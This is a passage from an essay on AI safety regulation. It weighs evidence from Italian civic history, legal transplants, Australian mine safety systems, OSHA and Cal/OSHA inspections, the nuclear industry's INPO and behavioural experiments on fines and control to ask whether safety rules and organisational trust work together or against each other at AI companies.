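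Two decades later, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales tested the historical part of Putnam's theory in *Long-Term Persistence*. Medieval city-states arose only in the north and centre of Italy, but many towns there never became one. By comparing over 5,000 towns within that area, the economists kept the gap between north and south from driving their results. Towns that had governed themselves in the Middle Ages had about two more non-profit organisations per thousand inhabitants than the others (the average was 6.4). They were also more likely to have an organ-donation association, and their pupils cheated less in a national maths test.

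Guiso and colleagues tested whether these towns were simply in better places by comparing cities that had a bishop in the Middle Ages with cities that didn't. In the north, a city with a bishop was more likely to become independent, because he could guarantee the citizens' pact to help each other. In the south, the Normans prevented independence whether or not a city had a bishop. If bishops' cities had some other lasting advantage, it should therefore appear in both halves of the country. In the north, cities that had a bishop have more civic life today on all three measures. In the south, they are more likely to have an organ-donation association, but they don't differ significantly in the number of non-profits or in cheating.

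This is fairly good evidence that civic habits can outlast the institutions that produced them by 500 years. It supports only part of Putnam's argument, because Guiso and colleagues measured civic life and not the quality of government. It also partly supports Tarrow and Levi, since the habits seem to have come from a form of government. Guiso and colleagues think self-government taught people that their own efforts could make a difference, and that parents and teachers passed this belief on. They found that schoolchildren in the former city-states held it more strongly.

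### Laws copied from other countries

Some scholars of law and economics make a related argument about familiarity instead of trust. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, most countries took their legal systems from a few others, mainly England, France and Germany. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001 draft, published 2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard asked why these laws worked much better in some places than in others.

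They argued that a law works only if people understand it well enough to use it. Even a rule against stealing leaves open whether it covers grazing too many animals on common land, or picking up something its owner seems to have abandoned. Judges and citizens settle such questions with ideas they already share. When people don't share the ideas behind a law, they ignore it or apply it in ways lawmakers never intended. They then have little reason to demand better courts, so the courts stay weak.

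The study covered 49 countries, of which 10 had developed their own legal systems and 39 had imported one. It counted an importing country as "receptive" if the country had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the basic principles. Japan was receptive because its officials studied foreign systems and then wrote a civil code, mostly on the German model, that left room for local custom. Australia was receptive because the settlers brought English law with them. Colombia was not receptive, because it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and made its few changes without understanding how they might affect business.

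To measure how well the law worked in practice, the authors combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption. The 28 unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the others, after allowing for the legal family they had imported and for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Receptive importers did about as well as the countries that had written their own laws. The difference had little to do with the text of the laws, since imported laws protected shareholders and creditors about as well on paper as laws written at home.

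Berkowitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate that the weaker legal institutions that went with unreceptive importing divided national income per person by roughly 2.7. They calculated that Colombia's income per person, which was $1,400 in 1994, would have been about $3,785 if the country had imported its law receptively.

That figure deserves little confidence. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so there were few similar countries to compare. Colonists also brought more than law, and some of what they brought could have affected both courts and incomes. The result for legal institutions is more reliable, because it held when the authors reclassified doubtful cases such as Mexico and Spain, and when they used alternative ratings from 1997 and 1998.

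An AI company could adopt a safety framework just as blindly. California's law lists the subjects a framework must cover, and a new developer's lawyers could cover them all by adapting a competitor's published text. The engineers would then work under thresholds and procedures that none of them had thought through. Berkowitz and colleagues recommend spending money on information and training before a country adopts a foreign law. A company might do the equivalent by having its engineers argue over the framework before anyone signs it.

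### One safety system in five mines

The evidence closest to the AI laws comes from mining. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. The industry's fatality rate was more than twice the national average. Two of the country's three mining jurisdictions already required mines to have safety management systems. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of rule management-based.

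The researchers spent two days at each mine and interviewed 151 people in private, about half of them managers. They also interviewed 12 people from corporate management, and the companies gave them injury statistics and audit results. They call the companies Minerals Inc and Coal Company to protect everyone involved.

Minerals Inc had grown largely by buying existing mines. About seven years before the study, its head office was disappointed with the company's safety record and imposed one set of safety standards on every mine. Each mine had to run a safety management system, submit to audits, report through a shared database and have people observe how others worked. Although these were company rules rather than laws, head office's relationship to a mine was much like a regulator's to a firm.

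Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of the company's mines by combining injury figures and audit results over five years, giving more weight to recent years. The worst mine performed twice as badly as the best, even though all five had the same standards and audits. Workers at the three low-ranked mines strongly mistrusted their managers' motives and abilities, in marked contrast to workers at the two high-ranked mines.

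### How mistrust defeated the system

Some workers at the low-ranked mines did not report incidents because they feared they might "get nailed for something". Others ignored procedures that they thought existed to "protect management more than workers". They resisted the safety observations because they distrusted the managers' reasons for them, and they avoided discussing safety with managers.

More often, people complied only on paper. Miners at one mine had to fill in a card analysing the hazards of their work at the start of every shift and before each new job. They readily admitted that they commonly took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in ahead of time. An auditor who only counted cards would have found none missing.

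This mistrust was old. Australian mining had a history of strikes, lockouts and disasters, and older miners told younger ones about particular betrayals by managers. These stories lasted longest at isolated mines, where many people spent their whole working lives. The mines with the worst relations also had the highest turnover of managers, so few managers can have stayed long enough to earn trust.

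Underground, the system depended on deputies, the lowest rank of manager, because senior managers seldom saw a crew at work, especially at night. But deputies came from the crews and spent nearly all day with them, and many were unsure whether they were managers or workers. A deputy who enforced the rules risked his friendships. If he stopped production for safety reasons, he might also get a humiliating reprimand from his supervisor. One deputy who had lost his supervisor's support in this way promised, "I won't let that happen again." For many deputies, the safest course was to have as little to do with the system as possible.

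Middle managers, such as engineers and shift supervisors, often saw the system as paperwork and production as their real job. At the lowest-ranked mines, they let safety tasks pile up long past their deadlines. Some refused to report these tasks because their superiors could have used the reports to check up on them. One mine manager complained that information stopped at middle managers because they thought knowledge was power.

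The best mines at both companies had the same bitter history, but their managers had overcome much of it. They answered complaints promptly, even if the answer was no, and they trained deputies and supported their decisions. One manager had closed his mine at great expense to deal with a safety problem, and his workers spoke highly of him. At one mine, workers had welcomed the safety observations that others resisted. Managers had involved a respected group of miners early, and the miners came to think of the programme as their own. Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that managers can build trust deliberately, so the view that rules need trust does not imply that low-trust companies are hopeless.

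### Coal Company and the external mandate

Coal Company had always left safety to its individual mines. It stopped doing so partly because it had grown too large and partly because its competitors had adopted company-wide systems. New government regulations also emphasised safety management systems and hazard controls, and the authorities had begun to prosecute individual managers. The company responded with common standards for all its mines and regular outside audits.

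Head office accepted the approach reluctantly. One of its leaders admitted, "I do not have a head for safety management systems". Many mine managers doubted that head office had the skill or commitment to make the standards work. One said his mine had to respond to the new regulations and would do so by itself, whatever the company's standards required.

The company's eight mines varied about as much as those of Minerals Inc, with the best ranked roughly twice as highly as the worst. Most, if not all, of the lower-ranked mines had mistrust between managers and workers. At one, managers had abandoned an attempt to cut jobs, and workers set out to isolate the managers they blamed until those managers left. At another, a hiring decision had split the workforce into two camps that refused to speak to each other. A safety system that relies on people sharing information has little chance of working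 in such conditions. Managers at the low-ranked mines also told workers to put safety first while pressing them harder on production. At one, workers said they would get into trouble for taking the time to fill in their safety cards.

Gunningham and Sinclair argue that externally mandated systems can't change behaviour at a mine without a supportive culture. Their evidence for this is thinner than their evidence about Minerals Inc's internal rules. The regulations were only one of several pressures on Coal Company, and its new standards were still at an early stage. Some of its mine managers also seem to have taken the regulations more seriously than head office did, which suggests that a law can influence managers at a site even when the company's leaders are half-hearted about it.

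### How far the mining evidence goes

With only five mines, if three have high mistrust, chance alone would put those three at the bottom of the ranking one time in 10. The similar pattern at Coal Company makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the researchers worked with the companies to choose all the mines and deliberately included both good and bad ones, so the twofold gap may not be typical of the industry.

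The ranking includes audit results, so a mine where people ignored the safety system would have scored badly partly for that reason, whether or not anyone got hurt. Injury figures may make a mine look safer than it is, because workers who are afraid to report injuries leave them out of the count. The ranking could therefore overstate or understate the true gap in safety.

Poor safety may also cause mistrust, since workers who have seen colleagues hurt have good reason to doubt their managers. This can't explain all the mistrust at Coal Company, some of which began with job cuts and hiring decisions. But isolation and constant turnover of managers could have damaged both trust and safety, and interviews at a single point in time can't separate these causes.

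Gunningham and Sinclair say that Minerals Inc's system improved safety at some mines and failed at others, as would be expected if rules and trust were complements. But their ranking compares how safe the mines were under the system, not how much each had improved. The high-trust mines may already have been safer before the system arrived, which would be the same problem as with Putnam's evidence. Studies of hospital reforms address this problem more directly.

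However, Australian mining became substantially safer from the 1990s onwards, while companies were adopting these systems. The improvement shows up in deaths, which are hard to hide. The systems may not have caused it, but it is some evidence against the view that they are useless in an industry with so much mistrust.

### What carries over to AI companies

The point about discretion applies best to AI. Gunningham and Sinclair observe that an inspector can measure the height of a guardrail whether or not the company is trustworthy, but a safety management system leaves much more to interpretation. SB 53's duty to publish a report when releasing a model is similarly easy to check, while the duty to identify and manage catastrophic risks requires more judgement. To meet the second duty, an AI company could easily produce an equivalent of the cards that miners filled in at home, such as a risk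 assessment written after it had already decided to launch.

Team leaders in AI companies are probably in a similar position to deputies. They are often engineers who work alongside the people they supervise. They share the team's deadlines and may be the first to decide whether a strange result is worth reporting. The model arrangement in the EU's Code gives the main responsibilities to boards and executives, but at Minerals Inc the executives were committed and competent, and the system still failed several levels below them.

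Other features of the mines have no close counterpart in AI companies. Miners who ignore a hazard may be killed by it, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have never met the engineers who built the model. AI engineers are also well paid and can usually find another job, so an engineer who distrusts the managers may resign instead of filling in forms dishonestly. The company then loses the person most likely to have spoken up. Injuries are common enough in mines for researchers to rank the mines by them. A company worried about rare catastrophes has no such count, so it could go for years without finding out that its safety system had become a ritual.

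The Italian evidence is more remote. Putnam measured how people in whole regions behaved towards each other over decades, while a fast-growing AI company may have many employees who joined last year. His regional governments also weren't competing to release a product. His study is useful mainly for the mechanism it describes, in which people cooperate because their colleagues will notice and remember if they don't. That mechanism can also work against safety, because colleagues in a team that admires speed will remember who delayed the launch.

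### Manheim's argument for AI

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, has applied the argument to AI. He argues that audits, standards and methods of risk analysis can help people who care about safety become safer, but that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people don't care, as happens when auditors examine a fraudulent company or car makers cheat on emissions tests. The problem in the mines was slightly different, because the miners presumably cared about their own safety but did not trust the people in charge of it. An AI company probably needs staff who both care about safety and trust their managers.

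Manheim expects a safety culture to be hard to build in AI. It usually requires agreement about what the risks are, which AI researchers don't have. People also pay more attention to dangers they face every day or that could hurt them personally, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Most safety cultures grow out of routines such as checklists and drills, which deal with known, current hazards and are hard to write for dangers nobody has yet seen.

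He also thinks the field has inherited the wrong habits from academic researchers, who value openness and seldom consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which value speed. In his view, AI companies don't put safety ahead of profit, whereas airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators understand that a safety problem can bring everything to a halt. He adds that AI companies don't hire people for their interest in safety culture, and that managers who want to prioritise safety can't do much if their staff don't.

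He may be too generous to the older industries. The nuclear industry began to talk about safety culture only after Chernobyl, which suggests that an industry can acquire one late, though in this case it took a disaster.

Manheim suggests that companies can look for risks before they materialise, through formal risk analysis and by having people attack their systems to find weaknesses. Repeating these exercises might give AI companies the routines they lack. He also thinks audits can do some good in the near term, before a company has a safety culture, by making it common knowledge that the company is unsafe. Audits used this way don't require the company's staff to trust each other, but they do depend on the auditor's competence and independence, and on customers, investors or regulators being willing to act on a bad report.

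## The view that rules do most where the culture is weak

If audits can do some good at a company that has no safety culture yet, as Manheim thinks, perhaps such companies are where rules do the most good. People who hold this view regard rules and culture as substitutes. Their case has three premises:

1. Careless companies have the most harm left to prevent.
2. Penalties work even on people who trust neither each other nor the regulator.
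3. Fair enforcement can create trust where there was none.

The argument needs the first two together, because a careless company's many hazards support it only if the rule can reduce them. But the rule doesn't have to work as well at a careless company as at a careful one. Suppose a careless firm has 20 preventable injuries a year and a careful one has two. If an inspection prevents a fifth of the injuries at the careless firm and half at the careful one, it prevents four at the first and one at the second. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept most of what Gunningham and Sinclair found in the mines and still want to send inspectors to the worst mines.

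The third premise is more ambitious. Putnam thought trust produced good government, and this premise reverses the order.

### Where the preventable harm is

The best evidence on the first premise comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which for some years chose some of the workplaces it inspected by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have helped most, and found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

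So inspections seem to prevent the most harm at the most dangerous workplaces. This only partly supports the view that rules do most where the culture is weak, since a workplace can have many injuries because it is large or because the work is hazardous even when people are careful.

A regulator also has to find the careless firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), OSHA chose firms for planned inspections solely by the injury rate each workplace had reported for the previous year. This often led inspectors to "sheep in wolves' clothing", while they missed serious dangers elsewhere. A firm that records every injury looks worse than one whose workers don't report theirs. An AI regulator that sent its auditors to whichever company reported the most incidents would have the same problem, and might encourage companies to report fewer.

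### Random inspections in California

The second premise has been easier to test because Cal/OSHA, California's workplace regulator, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Each pair was matched by industry and region, and as far as possible by number of employees.

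Random choice matters because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident. Levine (2012), discussing the study, told Congress that injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so an inspection can get credit for an improvement it didn't cause. The study also used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator, because an inspection gives firms no new reason to record claims differently. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them, which can make an inspection look as if it caused injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

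Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries a year and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the comparison firms. The larger fall in costs may mean that inspections prevented serious injuries in particular. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales, and 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others.

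The US Department of Labor's review rates the experiment's causal evidence as "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names and had to build the comparison group afterwards. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

A later study of the federal lottery covered 13,251 workplaces and found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by 4 per cent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The 9 per cent in the 2023 paper comes from the same federal programme. The estimates may differ partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, and researchers can allow for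 this in different ways. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but by less than the Californian figures alone suggest.

### What the experiment leaves open

None of these studies measured culture. An average fall of 9.4 per cent could mean a fall of about 19 per cent at the half of the firms with the weakest cultures and none at the others, or the reverse. Levine estimates that the firms in the Californian study were about three times as risky as the average firm in the state, but this reflects their industries as much as their habits.

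The result counts against the claim that rules achieve nothing without trust. The firms improved on average, although nobody had picked them for their good relations with staff or the regulator. If inspections did a little harm at the firms with weak cultures, the others must have improved a great deal to produce that average.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, distinguish two ways an inspection might reduce injuries. The firm may just correct the faults the inspector cited, or the visit may shock managers into paying more attention to safety in general. A firm can make the first kind of improvement, such as fitting a missing machine guard, even if its workers trust no one. The second kind would be more useful for AI, because an inspector can't see the dangers by walking round a laboratory.

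### Citations for a missing document

California has also tried a rule much closer to the AI laws. Since 1991 it has required every employer to run an injury and illness prevention programme, which, like a mandated safety framework, is management-based regulation. Employers must tell workers about risks, survey the workplace regularly, correct the hazards they find, train staff and investigate injuries.

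RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the programme, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012), *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*. Inspectors had found violations in about a quarter of their inspections. What happened next depended on which violation they cited, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), a copy of RAND's press release:

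| What inspectors cited | Share of all inspections | Injuries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of a written programme | About 20% | No evidence of a reduction |
| Failure to train workers, find and correct hazards, or investigate injuries | About 5% | More than 20% lower over the next two years |

At a workplace with 100 employees, the reduction in the second row is about one injury a year. Inspectors did not decide at random whom to question closely, so this is weaker evidence than the inspection experiment. But firms that neglect training or injury investigations are roughly the closest the study has to firms with weak cultures, and they improved substantially once an inspector identified what they were neglecting, as the substitutes view predicts.

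The first row explains why the programme as a whole achieved so little. RAND found no evidence that the programme reduced California's rate of workplace deaths. Mendeloff thinks the main reason is that inspectors often did no more than read the employer's document. The average penalty for not having the document was $150, while most estimates of the value of preventing an injury are $15,000 or more. Employers usually complied after a citation, but the share of first inspections that found a violation was the same in 2007 as in 1993. Firms that inspectors hadn't visited either hadn't heard of the rule or weren't worried about it.

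RAND suggested that inspectors start from the injuries and hazards they find and ask why the employer's programme had not prevented them. An AI regulator could do the same with incident reports by asking which part of the company's framework should have caught the problem. A company that had copied its framework from a competitor would find that question hard to answer.

### Symbolic structures and real ones

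Paper compliance can result from the design of a law as well as from laziness. In a 1992 study, the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how American employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules in response to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Edelman called these offices and rules *symbolic structures* because they made compliance visible to courts and the public whether or not anyone's chances of being hired had changed. She expected them where a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced. SB 53 fits the first two descriptions fairly well.

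Edelman thought such structures could gain substance over time. The people who work in a new office help decide what compliance means in their organisation, and some take the job seriously. For example, an AI company might appoint a chief risk officer to satisfy the EU's Code, and she might then expect to see test results before a launch.

In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when organisations keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely to if they had a poor record of compliance.

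Self-regulation achieved least at the facilities with the most to put right, which fits poorly with the substitutes view. But this is compatible with RAND's result. In California, an inspector had found the particular failure and expected the firm to correct it, whereas a facility that promises to audit itself also has to find its own failures. Careless firms may respond well when an inspector tells them what is wrong, but poorly when they are asked to find the problems themselves.

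Pennsylvania's scheme for certified workplace safety committees had mixed results for a similar reason. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) reports that injuries fell at firms that trained their committee members as required. But so many firms neglected this and other requirements that the researchers could not detect an overall effect of the programme.

### A more direct test on building sites

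Hamideh, Blatter and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction*, tested whether compulsory prevention programmes like California's have more effect where good practice is scarce. They used injury rates for plumbers, painters, electricians and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008, along with data on which states had made the programmes compulsory. They used the share of construction workers in a union as a stand-in for existing safety practice, because unions and contractors jointly run apprenticeships that teach much of what the programmes require.

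Their model has the same form as the second equation in the worked example, but it uses the union share in place of culture and predicts percentage changes. Where few workers belonged to unions, mandatory programmes reduced all injuries by 32 per cent and the most serious category by 38 per cent. A state where 5 per cent of construction workers were union members would have about 3.3 serious injuries a year per 100 full-time workers instead of 5.4. The effect shrank as the union share rose, and above a share of about 20 per cent the researchers could no longer be confident that the programmes reduced injuries overall.

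The substitutes view predicts this pattern, but there are reasons for caution. A union share measures training and bargaining power rather than trust, and the strikes in Australian mining suggest that organised workers can deeply distrust their managers. Hamideh and colleagues had no data on how strictly each state enforced its rule. They tried to adjust for injuries that firms conceal, but admit that a sceptical reader may doubt they succeeded. For instance, if compulsory programmes encouraged union members to report more injuries, the data would understate the real improvement on union sites. The publisher is also the research arm of the American building unions, which had an interest in the report's other main finding, that union workers have fewer injuries.

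### How impartial institutions might create trust

The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle have made the best-known argument for the third premise, most fully in *The State and Social Capital* (2008). They think people learn whether strangers are trustworthy largely from how police, courts and other public officials treat them.

The reasoning has three steps. If officials take bribes, people conclude that others, who have no public duty to be honest, must be worse. They also see their neighbours paying bribes to get ahead. Eventually they have to pay bribes themselves, and someone who cheats to get by has little reason to think that others don't. Impartial officials reverse each step, so trust in other people depends less on whether people like the government than on whether it applies its rules to everyone in the same way.

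Surveys from many countries fit this account, since people tend to trust each other more where institutions are fair and effective. But trusting societies may also find it easier to build such institutions, and it is hard to tell from comparing countries which came first. Guiso and colleagues' study of medieval city-states provides some evidence that government can shape civic habits, though this may have taken centuries.

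Trust could develop much faster within an industry. A company may be willing to delay a risky product if it is confident that its competitors will have to do the same, and a regulator that treats them all alike can give it that confidence. Trust among a company's own staff also depends on how the regulator enforces the rules. If an engineer reports a violation and the regulator acts on it without her career suffering, her colleagues learn that speaking up is safe. They will not learn this if the regulator overlooks the same offence at a favoured company.

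### US nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

A presidential commission recommended reforms to the nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* follows Joseph Rees in classifying the presidential commission's main themes as management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. A company can easily set up only management involvement on paper.

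By the end of that year, the companies that ran the plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It had no legal powers. Every year or two it sent a team to each plant, including experienced people borrowed from other companies, to watch the staff work and grade the plant. INPO kept the results from the public but gave them to the company's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives also learned how their plants compared with everyone else's, which embarrassed those at the bottom. The companies' mutual insurer also took the grades into account when it set premiums.

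Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" in *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than 100 interviews. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling, credits INPO with much of the later improvement, and argues that self-regulation can be remarkably effective. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which gave each company a stake in how the others ran their plants.

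INPO also needed the regulator's backing for its peer pressure to work. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, because managers could ignore it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

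The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, rather than INPO, because their members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It also stresses the new regulations and stricter enforcement after the accident. The watchdog group POGO criticised the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), which counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants, although the NRC had declared some of the issues resolved as early as 1978.

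INPO, the new regulations and public pressure all came at about the same time, so nobody can measure their separate effects. Rees also interviewed mostly people inside the system, and INPO's secrecy makes their accounts hard to check. Still, the industry went from what he considers appalling practices to much better ones within about a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust has to come before rules.

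The trust may not have come from rules alone. INPO's first head, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, recruited many colleagues from the nuclear navy. They brought a demanding safety culture, so INPO may have spread an existing culture more than it created a new one.

### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

Two features of the nuclear industry made cooperation unusually easy. The companies shared liability for one another's accidents, in law and in public opinion. If the damage exceeds a plant's own insurance, the Price-Anderson Act makes every other reactor operator contribute. The companies also didn't compete on price. Most were regional monopolies, and state authorities set their prices, so a company lost no customers by telling another how to run its reactor more safely.

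AI companies share some reputational risk, because a disaster at one of them could bring strict rules or a public backlash for all. But no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that scholars have looked to nuclear liability law as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. Requiring every large developer to pay into a fund after such an accident would recreate part of what made nuclear companies care about each other's plants.

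Hatz also lists differences that would be harder to remove, including the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement about its risks. By contrast, nuclear operators had all seen the same meltdown, and most of them ran similar reactors for decades.

Competition is the most obvious difference. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark argues that spending more on safety makes a company release its models later, lose customers and possibly lose the investors who pay for its next model. He cites Anthropic, which abandoned a safety commitment in 2026 and said that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

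He proposes *supervised self-regulation*, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules under a government agency. His example is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could require outside experts to attack every new model before release. The rule would bind all the large developers, so none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. Stockbrokers compete fiercely for customers, so price competition may be less of an obstacle to self-regulation if the government makes membership compulsory. INPO is a better precedent for helping companies learn from each other, and FINRA for making them all take part.

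The voluntary White House accord does not bind companies in this way, and the private certifiers in California's 2025 draft of SB 813 would not have belonged to the industry.

Mark accepts that companies might capture a body they pay for, but argues that they already influence AI policy through lobbying that nobody can see. He proposes a board with one seat for each member company, plus independent directors approved by the supervising agency. With six member companies, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote them. Those directors would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise when the companies were exaggerating the cost of a test.

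The body would get some of that knowledge by borrowing research and safety staff from the companies to help write its audit rules. INPO also borrowed staff, and a reviewer from another nuclear plant had strong reason to be frank, because an accident at the plant under review could have closed his own. But an AI engineer who reviewed a competitor's unreleased model would learn its commercial secrets, so the competitor would have good reason to refuse her access.

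## The view that formal rules can weaken trust

Formal rules may weaken the goodwill they rely on. After Three Mile Island, engineers who inspected each other's nuclear plants could be frank partly because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept their findings from the public. If a law had made INPO pass every criticism to a prosecutor, the engineers might have put less in writing.

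Suppose an AI company responds to a new safety law by making its engineers log every odd result within a day. An engineer who used to mention such results to a colleague over lunch may now think that her managers expect her to hide problems, and feel less inclined to help them. If a late entry costs her team $50, she may start to see lateness as something the team can pay for instead of something to feel bad about. If managers count the entries, she may work on producing tidy ones instead of finding out why the model behaved oddly.

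### A fine for late parents

The best-known experiment took place in 1998 at 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, but parents often came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) counted late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least 10 minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70. The researchers removed the fine 12 weeks later.

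| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The popular explanation is that the fine made parents see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about using it. Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to what parents learned from the fine. The contract had not mentioned lateness, and a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. The fine suggested that nothing worse than a small charge would happen. Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as it would if parents were testing the centre's reaction, and it stayed high after the fine ended because parents still knew what they had learned.

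On this explanation, developers also learn about the consequences of a violation from the maximum penalty in an AI safety law. A developer that had feared something worse might be relieved by how low California's maximum is.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described similar situations to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. The study also found little sign that the fine weakened people's social motives. These results cast some doubt on the original finding but do not refute it, because people may not predict their own behaviour well, especially when they are not in the situation described.

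When a French city later fined parents for lateness, it got the opposite result from Haifa. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme, explained that the fines were a response to the trouble lateness caused staff, and kept the option of excluding a child. Any of these differences might account for the result, but the first two resemble what worked at the Australian mine, where managers brought in respected miners before starting safety observations.

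### The cost of a minimum requirement

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied what a requirement signals. In their laboratory game, an agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. A principal receives two points for each one given up, and can impose a minimum before the agent decides. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose it.

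Many agents gave more than the minimum when the principal left them free, but were less generous when the principal imposed it. With a minimum of five points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 and 18. Control raised the average only when the minimum was 20, from about 17 to 25. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

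Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game four times with the lower minimums and published the results in 2012. They also found that control had a hidden cost, but it was usually too small for control to clearly backfire. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. Engineers at an AI company might therefore be less resentful if executives had to record their own decisions about risk in the same log.

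### Why moderate enforcement can do worst

In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) modelled how honesty changes over a longer period. In their game, a client decides whether to hire a contractor. If she doesn't, each gets 50 cents. If she does and he keeps the contract, each gets $1.50. If he breaks it and a court holds him liable, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20 after legal costs. If the court doesn't hold him liable, he gets $2.50 and she gets 20 cents.

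Some contractors care only about money, and others are honest and never break a contract. The client can tell which kind she is dealing with. The table gives what each side can expect from a breach:

| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Contractor's expected payoff from breaking it (keeping it pays $1.50) | Client's expected payoff if he breaks it (not hiring pays $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
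| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 10 per cent, a dishonest contractor would break the contract, and the client would be better off not hiring him. She hires only honest contractors, who earn $1.50 while the others earn 50 cents. At 50 per cent, a dishonest contractor still breaks the contract, but the client hires him anyway because she can expect 85 cents. He now earns $1.85, which is more than an honest contractor earns. At 90 per cent, breaking the contract doesn't pay, so everyone keeps it and honesty makes no difference to income.

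Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever disposition earns more becomes more common. Honesty then spreads under weak enforcement and dies out under moderate enforcement. To state the range exactly, measure everything against the $1 that each side gains from a completed contract. Let *a* be the client's loss from a breach that goes uncompensated, *b* the contractor's extra gain from that breach, and *c* his legal costs if he loses. Honesty dies out if the probability of enforcement, *p*, satisfies

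a/(1 + a) < p < b/(b + c).

Here *a* and *c* are 0.3 and *b* is 1, so the harmful range runs from about 23 to 77 per cent. Clients are careful below that range, and contractors are careful above it.

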